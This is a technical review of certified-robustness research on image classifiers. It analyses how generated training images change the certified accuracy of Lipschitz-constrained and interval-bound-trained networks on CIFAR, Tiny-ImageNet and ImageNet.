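On CIFAR-100, SortNet's certified accuracy nearly doubled, while the l-infinity-distance net gained only about a point from almost the same starting level. SortNet reached 17.28%, 16.69% and 17.25% with the three large pools of generated images, so a lucky run with those images doesn't explain its gain. But its baseline is a single run without dropout, and Altstidl and colleagues report no CIFAR-100 baseline with dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the baseline by 2.3 to 2.6 points. A similar or larger effect on CIFAR-100 would reduce SortNet's gain by the same amount.

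The l-infinity-distance net may have gained so little because it is hard to train when there are many classes. In the SortNet paper, Zhang and colleagues tried the improved 2021 procedure on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and tuned several of its settings. Certified accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 1/255 was 11.04%, compared with 17.92% for a SortNet followed by a small ordinary network. They suspected that the procedure doesn't suit datasets with many classes. If the problem is in training, more images might not fix it.

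LOT's gain of 3.64 points over the 32.92% baseline on CIFAR-100 is less certain than its gain on CIFAR-10. *LOT* reports 34.59% for the 40-layer network on real CIFAR-100 images and 35.54% for a 30-layer one, both well above that baseline. Compared with those figures, generated images added about 2 points and 1 point, respectively.

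## What happens when interval-bound training is given generated images?

When Altstidl and colleagues added up to 10 million generated images to the training data of MTL-IBP, an interval-bound training method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to zero. They concluded that the method cannot benefit from generated data. Their figures better fit the explanation that, with a large pool of images, the radius used in training may never have come near the radius at which they tested the networks.

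### Passing a box through a layer

If the box of permitted inputs has a center μ and a radius r for each input value, a linear layer with weights W and constants b turns it into a new box with

center Wμ + b and radius |W| r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. An increasing activation such as ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval separately. Gowal, Dvijotham and several others proposed this procedure in 2019, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), it is at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training.

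For example, suppose an input has two values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker can shift each by up to 0.1. The layer has two units, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂. Their intervals are centered at 0.1 and 0.9, and both have a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. So h₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and h₂ between 0.7 and 1.1. ReLU raises the lower bound of h₁ to 0 and leaves the interval for h₂ unchanged.

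Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's score exceeds the other's by h₂ − 2.5h₁, where h₁ and h₂ are taken after ReLU. The interval bounds allow a lead as low as 0.7 − 2.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, so the certificate fails. But h₁ reaches 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.3, and h₂ is then 0.9, not 0.7. The lowest lead that can occur is 0.15, so no permitted change alters the prediction.

A slower verifier can often certify such an image by branch and bound. It picks a unit whose input can have either sign, here h₁, and treats the two cases separately. If h₁ is positive, the lead is −1.5x₁ + 3.5x₂, which is at least 0.15. If h₁ is zero or negative, ReLU outputs zero and the lead is h₂, which is at least 0.7. The lead is positive in both cases, so the proof succeeds. A deep network can have thousands of such units, and each split can double the number of cases, so a difficult image may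 take a long time.

### The MTL-IBP loss and the ramp-up

Training only on interval bounds makes a network easy to certify but costs a lot of clean accuracy. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, therefore mix the bounds with adversarial training. The loss of their method MTL-IBP is

loss = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound.

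L_attack is the cross-entropy loss on an input that an attack has perturbed. L_bound is the same loss computed from the lowest lead that the intervals allow over each rival class. L_attack can be lower than the true worst-case loss because the attack may miss the most harmful change, while L_bound can be higher because the intervals are too wide. In the example above, if the attack finds the lead of 0.15, L_attack is 0.62 and L_bound is 0.72. Setting α to 0 gives plain adversarial training, and 1 gives pure interval-bound training.

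Early in training, the bounds for a large box are almost useless. Positive and negative weights partly cancel when the layer computes the center, but not when it computes the radius, so the boxes widen quickly from layer to layer. The usual remedy is to start with a radius of zero and increase it gradually. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues used one warm-up epoch and then an 80-epoch ramp-up, which left 179 of the 260 epochs at the full radius.

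### The collapse on CIFAR-10

Altstidl and colleagues ran their MTL-IBP experiment during their paper's peer review. They trained for 260 or 520 epochs, with α set to either 0.5 or 0.05, the value De Palma and colleagues had used for ImageNet.

The caption of their results table appears to have clean and certified accuracy the wrong way round. Read literally, it gives a clean accuracy of 35.08% and a certified accuracy of 53.69% without generated images. This is impossible, because certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues published a clean accuracy of 53.35% and a certified accuracy of 35.44% at this radius, which confirms that the caption is reversed. With the labels corrected, these are the results for α = 0.5:

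| Generated images | Clean, 260 epochs | Certified, 260 epochs | Clean, 520 epochs | Certified, 520 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.69% | 35.08% | 54.68% | 35.95% |
| 50,000 | 55.46% | 34.14% | 55.64% | 34.74% |
| 100,000 | 57.70% | 32.04% | 55.88% | 34.57% |
| 200,000 | 66.04% | 21.07%* | 57.34% | 33.05% |
| 500,000 | 79.31% | 0.34%* | 68.63% | 17.57%* |
| 1 million | failed | failed | 79.10% | 0.54%* |
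| 5 million | 94.60% | 0.00% | 94.60% | 0.00%* |
| 10 million | 94.82% | 0.00% | 95.09% | 0.00% |

An asterisk marks a run in which Altstidl and colleagues stopped verification after 24 hours. These figures, and most of the clean accuracies beside them, cover only the test images that the verifier had finished by then. Some runs would have needed about two weeks, so 24 hours may have covered only around 700 of the 10,000 test images. With so few images, a certified accuracy near 30% has a sampling error of almost 2 points. The figures are also too high if the verifier finished the easy images first. Neither problem could produce a fall from 35% to zero, but both matter for the smaller differences. The run marked "failed" stopped with a program error.

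### Did training reach the full radius?

The results with 5 and 10 million images look like those of ordinary training. Clean accuracy is about 95%, close to the 96.0% that Carmon and colleagues got from a network trained without any robustness method, and far above the 53.69% of MTL-IBP on real images. A better verifier would not have helped, because the networks were not robust. Altstidl and colleagues report that the runs with 0% certified accuracy often finished quickly, because an attack that needs little compute had already found changes that caused the images to be misclassified.

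This is hard to explain if training used the full radius. At α = 0.05, 95% of the weight is on the attack loss, so the method is close to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training with a million EDM images and reached 63.35% accuracy under attack at the same radius. A weak attack during training can leave a network exposed to a stronger one, but at α = 0.5, half of the weight is on the bound loss, which doesn't depend on an attack.

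With generated images, α also had almost no effect on clean accuracy. Without them, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.05 raised clean accuracy by about 11 points in the 260-epoch runs. With 10 million generated images, the two values gave 94.82% and 94.84%. At a radius of zero, the attack loss and the bound loss are identical, so α has no effect. The radius may have stayed close to zero throughout the runs with generated images.

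A plausible cause is how the program counted epochs. Training code often increases the radius slightly after every batch and calculates the number of batches per epoch from the size of the dataset. Altstidl and colleagues drew 50,000 images per epoch in their main experiments. If they did the same here, but the program calculated the length of an epoch from the whole pool, the ramp-up would have become longer in proportion to the size of the pool. With 100,000 generated images, the pool holds 150,000 images, so the ramp-up would last 240 epochs instead of 80. It would last 400 epochs with 200,000 generated images, 880 with 500,000, and about 16,000 with 10 million.

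In the 260-epoch runs, certified accuracy collapsed between 100,000 and 500,000 generated images, which is where the ramp-up would no longer have fitted into training. The runs of 520 epochs provide a further check. If the radius grows steadily and the ramp-up setting stays at 80 epochs, one can calculate the radius at the end of each run. The table lists the runs with α = 0.5 that would not have completed the ramp-up, ignoring the warm-up epoch:

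| Generated images | Epochs | Calculated final radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 260 | 5.2/255 | 66.04% | 21.07% |
| 500,000 | 520 | 4.7/255 | 68.63% | 17.57% |
| 1 million | 520 | 2.5/255 | 79.10% | 0.54% |
| 500,000 | 260 | 2.4/255 | 79.31% | 0.34% |
| 5 million | 520 | 0.5/255 | 94.60% | 0.00% |
| 10 million | 520 | 0.3/255 | 95.09% | 0.00% |
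| 5 million | 260 | 0.3/255 | 94.60% | 0.00% |
| 10 million | 260 | 0.1/255 | 94.82% | 0.00% |

Runs with nearly the same calculated radius gave nearly the same results, even when one used twice as many generated images. As the calculated radius falls, clean accuracy rises until it levels off near 95%, while certified accuracy falls or stays the same. The runs at α = 0.05 also fit this pattern. With 200,000 generated images, certified accuracy was 8.12% after 260 epochs, which were too few to complete the ramp-up, and 26.72% after 520, which would have been enough.

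Certified training doesn't seem to need repeated images, which counts against the possibility that the results come from the network seeing each generated image less often when the pool is larger. In the 200-epoch runs of the Lipschitz-constrained network LOT, Altstidl and colleagues drew about 7 million generated images from a pool of 10 million, so the network saw most of the pool at most once. Its certified accuracy still rose by about 3 points. The l-infinity networks they tested, SortNet and the l-infinity-distance net, also improved with large pools from the same source. If the MTL-IBP runs used the same mixture of 30% real and 70% generated images, the network saw each real image about 78 times in 260 epochs, whatever the size of the pool.

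The stretched ramp-up is still an inference, because Altstidl and colleagues do not report the radius at the end of each run, and another fault that weakened the robust loss in proportion to pool size could produce the same pattern. Anyone with the trained networks could test the idea by certifying them at smaller radii. If it is right, the network trained for 260 epochs with 500,000 generated images should have substantial certified accuracy at 2/255, although it has almost none at 8/255.

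### Runs with small pools

The runs with small pools are more informative about the effect of generated images themselves, because they would have reached the full radius even with a stretched ramp-up. In all ten of these runs, across the two values of α and the two training lengths, clean accuracy was higher and certified accuracy was lower than in the matching run on real images. For example, at α = 0.5 and 520 epochs, 50,000 generated images raised clean accuracy by 0.96 points and lowered certified accuracy by 1.21 points.

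A longer ramp-up could account for part of this, since it leaves less time at the full radius. The largest loss among the fully verified runs, 3.04 points, came with 100,000 images and 260 epochs, where only about 20 epochs would have remained at that radius. But this can't explain everything, because the run with 50,000 generated images and 520 epochs would have had about 360 epochs at the full radius, twice as many as the 260-epoch run on real images, and its certified accuracy was still slightly lower (34.74% against 35.08%). Single runs can vary by 0.5 to 1 point, so a difference this small is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

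Lowering α also raises clean accuracy at the expense of certified accuracy, and generated images do not appear to give a better combination of the two than changing α would. At 520 epochs without generated images, clean and certified accuracy were 54.68% and 35.95% at α = 0.5, and 65.94% and 27.76% at α = 0.05. Linear interpolation between these two points gives a certified accuracy of about 35.3% at a clean accuracy of 55.64%. The run with 50,000 generated images had that clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 34.74%, about half a point lower. This comparison is rough because the figures at α = 0.05 come from incomplete verification.

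*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses multi-objective hyperparameter optimization, which searches for settings that give the best combinations of several measures. Running this search separately with and without generated images would compare the two kinds of training data more fairly than using a fixed α. Tuning matters a good deal for these methods. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, argues that published comparisons often copy earlier results despite differences in the verifier and its time limit, and that researchers systematically undertune their methods. Its team reran MTL-IBP and five related methods on MNIST and found lower certified error than the literature had reported.

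Altstidl and colleagues' claim that MTL-IBP cannot benefit is therefore stronger than their evidence. Their main gains for the Lipschitz-constrained networks came from pools of at least a million images. If the ramp-up did lengthen, no MTL-IBP run combined a pool of that size with training at the full radius. A direct test would fix the ramp-up at 80 epochs of 50,000 images each, use a million or more generated images, and let the verifier finish.

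## How much do the strongest certified networks owe to generated images?

Two newer Lipschitz-constrained networks, BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026), rival CHORD LiResNet for the highest certified accuracy. Both reached their best CIFAR results with generated images, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255 by 7.7 points for BRONet and 6.0 points for LipNeXt. On ImageNet, generated images added 3.1 points for BRONet, while LipNeXt was trained without them.

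### How the two networks work

BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025). It has the same layout as CHORD LiResNet, but most of its convolutions are orthogonal. A block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer starts from a matrix V of unconstrained weights, with m rows and n columns, and computes

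W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. W therefore reverses the part of the vector that lies in this space and leaves the rest unchanged. If V points along the first axis, for example, (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), which still has length 5. For a convolution, the layer uses the Fourier transform to turn it into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, then applies the formula to each matrix. The BRO formula doesn't need the repeated approximation that LOT uses to make its convolutions orthogonal, which Lai and colleagues found could still fall short of orthogonality after 50 steps.

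The logit annealing loss is

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · log p.

Here p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset of 2 from its score and dividing all scores by T. With β = 5, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.59 at p = 0.1, 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. Images with a large margin therefore have almost no further influence on training, which leaves capacity for other images. EMMA has a similar purpose, and BRONet uses both.

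LipNeXt, which two of CHORD LiResNet's developers helped create, uses its optimizer to keep its matrices orthogonal. An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, which would destroy orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies the weights by exp(A), where A is a small matrix whose transpose is −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation, so the product stays orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the optimizer needs only the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + …. Once per epoch, it replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

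LipNeXt also has no convolutions. To combine information from neighboring pixels, each block shifts a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of four directions. According to a theorem in *LipNeXt*, a single-channel convolution with wraparound borders preserves length only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%.

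These operations take little compute and work in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes very large networks practical. Brau and colleagues caution that, at this low precision, the validity of the Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The tables give certified accuracy at three l2 radii. Lai and colleagues ran CHORD LiResNet themselves, both with and without generated images.

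**CIFAR-10**

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
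| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

**CIFAR-100**

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 million | no | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 61.0% | 48.4% | 36.9% | 26.5% |
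| BRONet | 68 million | no | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain from generated images grows with the radius. BRONet gained 7.7 points at 36/255, 10.2 at 72/255 and 12.0 at 108/255, and the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt gained 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, Salman and colleagues found that extra photographs helped less at large radii. On CIFAR-100, the gains are between 5 and 9 points at every radius.

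BRONet's gains can't be attributed to the generated images alone. The runs with generated images used three of them for every real image, as CHORD LiResNet did, so the network processed four times as many images. Lai and colleagues also removed weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights, because it didn't help with generated images. Their results without generated images are averages of three runs, while *LipNeXt* doesn't give the number of runs.

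The 55.2% for the largest LipNeXt on CIFAR-100 needs confirmation. The network's certified accuracy drops by 8.4 points between radius zero and 36/255, then by another 16.0 points between 36/255 and 72/255. For the other networks in the table trained with generated images, each of these drops is between 10 and 13 points.

Generated images seem to make the networks more robust, not just easier to certify. Lai and colleagues attacked a smaller BRONet, trained only on real images, and it kept 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, so its true robust accuracy is at most 76.1%. The BRONet trained with generated images has a true robust accuracy of at least 78.3%. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 47.3% and 49.1%. The two networks differ in size, but their certified accuracies are within a point of each other when both are trained without generated images. At larger radii the ranges overlap, so the comparison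 is inconclusive there.

### Larger networks on real images

*LipNeXt* reports that as the network grew further, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. It attributes this to robust overfitting, a problem known from adversarial training, in which a network keeps improving on perturbed training images while getting worse on perturbed test images. It traces the overfitting to the small CIFAR training sets and adds generated images to reduce it.

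The published figures support this only in part. On real CIFAR-10 images, growing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 points, but lowered certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 72/255 and by 2.6 points at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose at all three radii. Any decline at 36/255 would have to begin above 256 million parameters. The paper gives no result for the 512-million-parameter network on real images alone, so we don't know how much that network gained from generated images. With generated images, growing the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised every figure on both datasets.

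The fall at 108/255 could also have a cause other than overfitting. A network can gain correct predictions on some images at the expense of large margins on others, which raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy at large radii. Comparing certified accuracy on training and test images would help distinguish the two explanations, because an overfitted network would do much better on the training images.

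Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern. The number of columns n in V controls how many different reflections a BRO layer can represent, and the layer can represent the most when n is half of m. On real CIFAR-100 images, raising n from an eighth to a half of m increased a smaller BRONet's clean accuracy from 52.8% to 54.1%, but certified accuracy fell from 40.2% to 39.7% at 36/255 and from 20.3% to 18.6% at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, Lai and colleagues kept n at an eighth of m to limit overfitting.

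*LipNeXt* says its scaling experiments cover depth, width and dataset size, but they vary only depth and width. They use 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or roughly half a million real photographs, and measure certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels increased its size from 64 million to a billion parameters and raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 barely changed certified accuracy, which went from 26.9% to 26.8%.

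Performance does not decline with width, which fits the idea that a larger training set lets a larger network improve. However, these images also differ from CIFAR in size and number of classes. Training the same networks on fractions of one dataset would test the idea more directly.

### ImageNet

Hu and colleagues were the first to use generated images for a Lipschitz-constrained network on ImageNet. They added 2 million images from a guided diffusion model and raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.0% to 38.3%. But they also replaced LiResNet with CHORD LiResNet, so their result doesn't show how much the images contributed.

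The later experiments of Lai and colleagues largely fill this gap. They trained CHORD LiResNet and BRONet on real images alone and then with 2 million images from EDM2, a successor to EDM. These are the results at 36/255:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 98 million | no | 47.3% | 35.3% |
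| CHORD LiResNet | 98 million | yes | 50.9% | 38.4% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Without generated images, CHORD LiResNet was only 0.3 points better than the older network, and both networks gained 3.1 points from the EDM2 images. Most of the 3.3-point improvement that Hu and colleagues reported therefore probably came from the generated images, although the two groups used different generators.

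Here, too, the amount of training may have differed. Every batch had 1,024 images, but in the runs with extra data, half the images in each batch were generated. If an epoch is one pass over the real images, those runs took twice as many steps.

The gains are smaller than on CIFAR and shrink at larger radii, to 2.4 points for BRONet at 72/255 and 2.0 at 108/255. ImageNet has about 1.28 million real training images, so the 2 million generated ones add about 1.6 per real image, compared with 80 on CIFAR-10. We can't tell from these runs whether ImageNet networks have less need for extra images or the experiment used too few.

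LipNeXt was trained only on real ImageNet images. Its billion-parameter version falls 0.4 points short of the BRONet trained with generated images, and its 2-billion-parameter version is 0.5 points ahead. *LipNeXt* claims a 3-point improvement over earlier work at this radius, but that comparison leaves out this BRONet, the best earlier result in its own table. Generated images and a much larger network brought similar improvements, but we can't tell from these runs whether the two would add up. An epoch took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 for BRONet, so the larger network isn't necessarily slower to train.

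### Tiny-ImageNet

On Tiny-ImageNet, the results with and without generated images mostly come from different papers:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 133 million | no | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| CHORD LiResNet | not listed | yes | 48.4% | 37.0% | 26.8% | 18.6% |
| BRONet | 75 million | no | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
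| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

In the first two rows, generated images appear to add 10.8 points at 36/255, but the baseline is weak. Lai and colleagues trained the baseline, and the result with generated images is from Hu and colleagues. The older LiResNet, trained on real images alone, had reached 30.6%, 4.4 points above this baseline. Overfitting may be one reason for the gap, and the training radius may be another. The radius was at most 72/255 for the older network and 108/255 in the settings that Lai and colleagues describe, and a larger training radius can lower certified accuracy at small radii.

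Only one comparison on Tiny-ImageNet uses the same network and research group, and in it the older LiResNet gained 3.0 points from generated images. The larger LipNeXt, trained without them, comes within 2.0 points of the best result that uses them, so a better network can make up much of the difference.

### Why the gains differ

The table compares the gains from generated images at 36/255, in percentage points:

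| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 49 million | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| CHORD LiResNet, Hu and colleagues | 83 million | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| CHORD LiResNet, Lai and colleagues | 83 million | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 6.0 | 7.1 |

Altstidl and colleagues found gains of about 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 for four other networks, two of them with l-infinity certificates.

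**Capacity.** The kind of network matters more than the number of parameters. Size doesn't explain the order of the gains, since the largest network in the table gained less than BRONet and CHORD LiResNet. CHORD LiResNet gained twice as much as LiResNet from similar generated images, probably because of its eight dense layers. That difference accounts for more than half of the gap between 3.2 and 8.9 points.

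Filtering the generated images had only a small effect in the tests by Hu and colleagues. It also can't explain much of the difference between the newer networks, because all of them probably used filtered images. Lai and colleagues describe their public image sets as filtered, and their CIFAR-10 set contains the 4 million images left after removing the worst 20% of 5 million.

CHORD LiResNet gained three times as much from generated data as the largest GloroNet of Altstidl and colleagues, and a difference in training length can hardly explain all of that gain. CHORD LiResNet processed about 160 million images in its 800 epochs with generated data, if an epoch is one pass over the real images, while the GloroNet processed 120 million and gained 2.9 points. Training length may still explain part of CHORD LiResNet's gain, because GloroNet's gain grew with longer training.

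A poorly tuned baseline would exaggerate the gain from generated images. When Lai and colleagues reran CHORD LiResNet with real images, it reached 69.8% on CIFAR-10 and 40.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.2% and 39.0% in the original paper. Against these higher baselines, the original gains shrink from 8.9 to 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11.1 to 9.9 on CIFAR-100, so most of the gain remains. BRONet's loss settings also don't favor generated images, because Lai and colleagues chose them using a small network trained on real CIFAR-100 images.

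A better architecture further reduces the gain from generated images. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt leads CHORD LiResNet by 3.4 points on real CIFAR-10 images, but by only 1.1 when both use generated images. BRONet's lead over CHORD LiResNet likewise shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 points. The choice of layer also matters less than the data. When Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of convolutional layer in the same design, all with generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

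## Why do generated images help networks that tend to underfit?

Hu and colleagues write that the best Lipschitz-constrained networks tend toward underfitting, meaning that they do poorly even on their training images. More images should not help an underfitting network much, yet generated images raised the certified accuracy of Hu and colleagues' own network by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10. The best explanation is that these networks also overfit, because they fail on many training images and on even more test images. Extra training data usually helps with overfitting, and generated images narrow the gap between training and test performance.

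### How well can these networks fit CIFAR-10?

The belief that these networks tend to underfit comes partly from experience. LiResNet could not fit the CIFAR-10 training set completely, and *LipNeXt* reports the same problem on CIFAR-100. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), by Prach and Lampert, remarks that fitting the training data generally seems harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalizing.

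Two papers also give theoretical arguments. In their LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth decision boundary requires d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR). Lai and colleagues show in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that a small Lipschitz constant limits Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of functions can match random labels, and that low complexity sets a lower bound on the margin loss a network can reach on its training images.

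These arguments concern a network's margins, not whether its predictions are correct. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions and smaller margins. 1-Lipschitz networks can therefore learn decision boundaries as complex as those of unconstrained networks, as Béthune and colleagues show. For certification, a network must also be able to give its training images the margins that the radius requires.

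Prach and Lampert (2024) tested this directly in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* and reversed their earlier view. They trained two 1-Lipschitz networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. The loss used a margin of √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Both networks fitted the training set robustly, and the fully connected one certified almost every training image even at a radius of 1. Both did much worse on the test images at every radius.

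A Lipschitz constraint therefore leaves enough capacity to fit 50,000 images with wide margins. Earlier networks may have failed to do so because of how researchers trained them. LiResNet, for example, trained for 800 epochs on images distorted by RandAugment, while Prach and Lampert found that robust overfitting takes many epochs. They add that their result applies only to the current amount of data, and that a much larger training set would require larger networks.

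The gap also appears under more usual conditions. With data augmentation, their convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images at 36/255. A network with this gap can improve a lot with additional images, even though this one is not particularly strong (LiResNet reached 66.9% on real images).

Prach and Lampert also examined the images themselves as a source of the gap. They used principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 components contain only about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on these components alone still classified 85% of the test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached a certified accuracy of 9%, even on the training images. The signal in these directions is so faint that a small perturbation can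 erase it.

The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, enough for wide margins. Without augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network certified 97% of the training images using only these components. With augmentation, it certified 64% of the training images but only 31% of the test images. An ordinary network did not generalize well from these components either, with a test accuracy of 43%. A certified network therefore cannot use much of what helps an ordinary network recognize new images, and has to rely more on strong features that are easy to memorize.

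The difficulty arises when a network has to generalize and keep wide margins at once. The network's design does not seem to be the obstacle, since Prach and Lampert built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the loss.

### Closing the generalization gap

Altstidl and colleagues suggest that generated images help by closing the generalization gap, which they measure as clean training accuracy minus clean test accuracy. Across their runs, the more the gap shrank, the more certified accuracy tended to rise. With enough generated images, the gap mostly disappeared in all four networks they tested.

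SortNet's results show that a network can underfit and overfit at the same time. After 3,000 epochs on real images without dropout, its clean test accuracy was 56.09%, which was 12.89 points below its training accuracy, therefore about 69%. It misclassified almost a third of its training images but still did far better on them than on new ones.

Dropout reduced the gap to 4.16 points, mainly by lowering training accuracy to about 57.5%. Altstidl and colleagues could therefore compare the same network with a small gap and a large one:

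| SortNet, 3,000 epochs | Gap on real images | Certified, real only | Certified, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| with dropout | 4.16 | 39.72% | 41.32% |
| without dropout | 12.89 | 37.44% | 41.71% |

Removing dropout lowered the score by 2.28 points on real images but raised it by 0.39 points with generated ones. The gain is small for single runs, but removing dropout also helped in every other matched comparison, at both training lengths and with pools of 1, 5 and 10 million generated images. Dropout and generated images thus partly substitute for each other, and once generated images prevent overfitting, dropout mostly makes it harder for the network to fit the data.

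This comparison is better evidence than the correlation across runs because the researchers changed the gap deliberately. In the correlation, a larger pool of generated images could narrow the gap and separately raise certified accuracy. The dropout results fit the idea that the size of the original gap determines much of the gain.

Changing LOT's learning-rate schedule gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Altstidl and colleagues replaced the original schedule, which lowers the rate in a few large steps, with a smooth decline. In the longest runs, the change raised LOT's certified accuracy by 0.35 to 1.10 points with generated images and by 0.04 to 0.79 points without them. The gain was about 0.3 to 0.4 points larger with generated images at each of the three network sizes, but single runs can differ by more than that.

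The change in the gap explains only part of the gain in certified accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues fitted a line for each network, relating the fall in the gap to the rise in certified accuracy. If closing the gap were the only cause, a run whose gap stayed the same would gain nothing, so every line would pass through the origin. Most of the lines have similar slopes but different offsets, so they can't all pass through it. The l-infinity-distance net also has a different slope. Because the lines differ between networks, one can't predict a new network's gain from its gap alone.

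Clean accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether margins learned on the training images carry over to new ones. SortNet's gap between training and test accuracy closed although its clean test accuracy did not rise, so its training accuracy must have fallen. Certified accuracy on the training and test images, as Prach and Lampert report it, would measure that transfer more directly.

### Are generated images easier to learn?

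Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on limited capacity. In their view, a Lipschitz-constrained network uses much of its capacity to memorize hard images, such as outliers and images very close to the decision boundary. Learning these does little for robustness, because no classifier could give them a wide margin. Generated images are easier on average, so adding them reduces the share of hard images and leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary.

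They contrast this with ordinary training, where a network can easily fit hard images and those images help it generalize. This would explain why adding many generated images can lower ordinary accuracy, as Azizi and colleagues found with about six generated images for every real one.

Hu and colleagues observed that training accuracy rises faster on generated images, and that certified accuracy increased with the generated share of each batch up to 75%. They inferred, but did not measure, that hard images had been using up capacity and that the network used the freed capacity to widen its margins. Their filter probably also made the generated images easier, but it removes both mislabeled and hard images, so the slight improvement it brought does not show which kind had been harmful.

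Two further observations are hard to reconcile with ease as the main cause:

- If networks gain because their capacity is scarce, those with less capacity should gain more. But CHORD LiResNet gained twice as much as the smaller LiResNet, and the largest versions of LOT and GloroNet gained slightly more than the smallest.
- If easier images are better, training on generated images alone should work best. But CHORD LiResNet did worse without real images, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is an odd problem for a network that lacks capacity.

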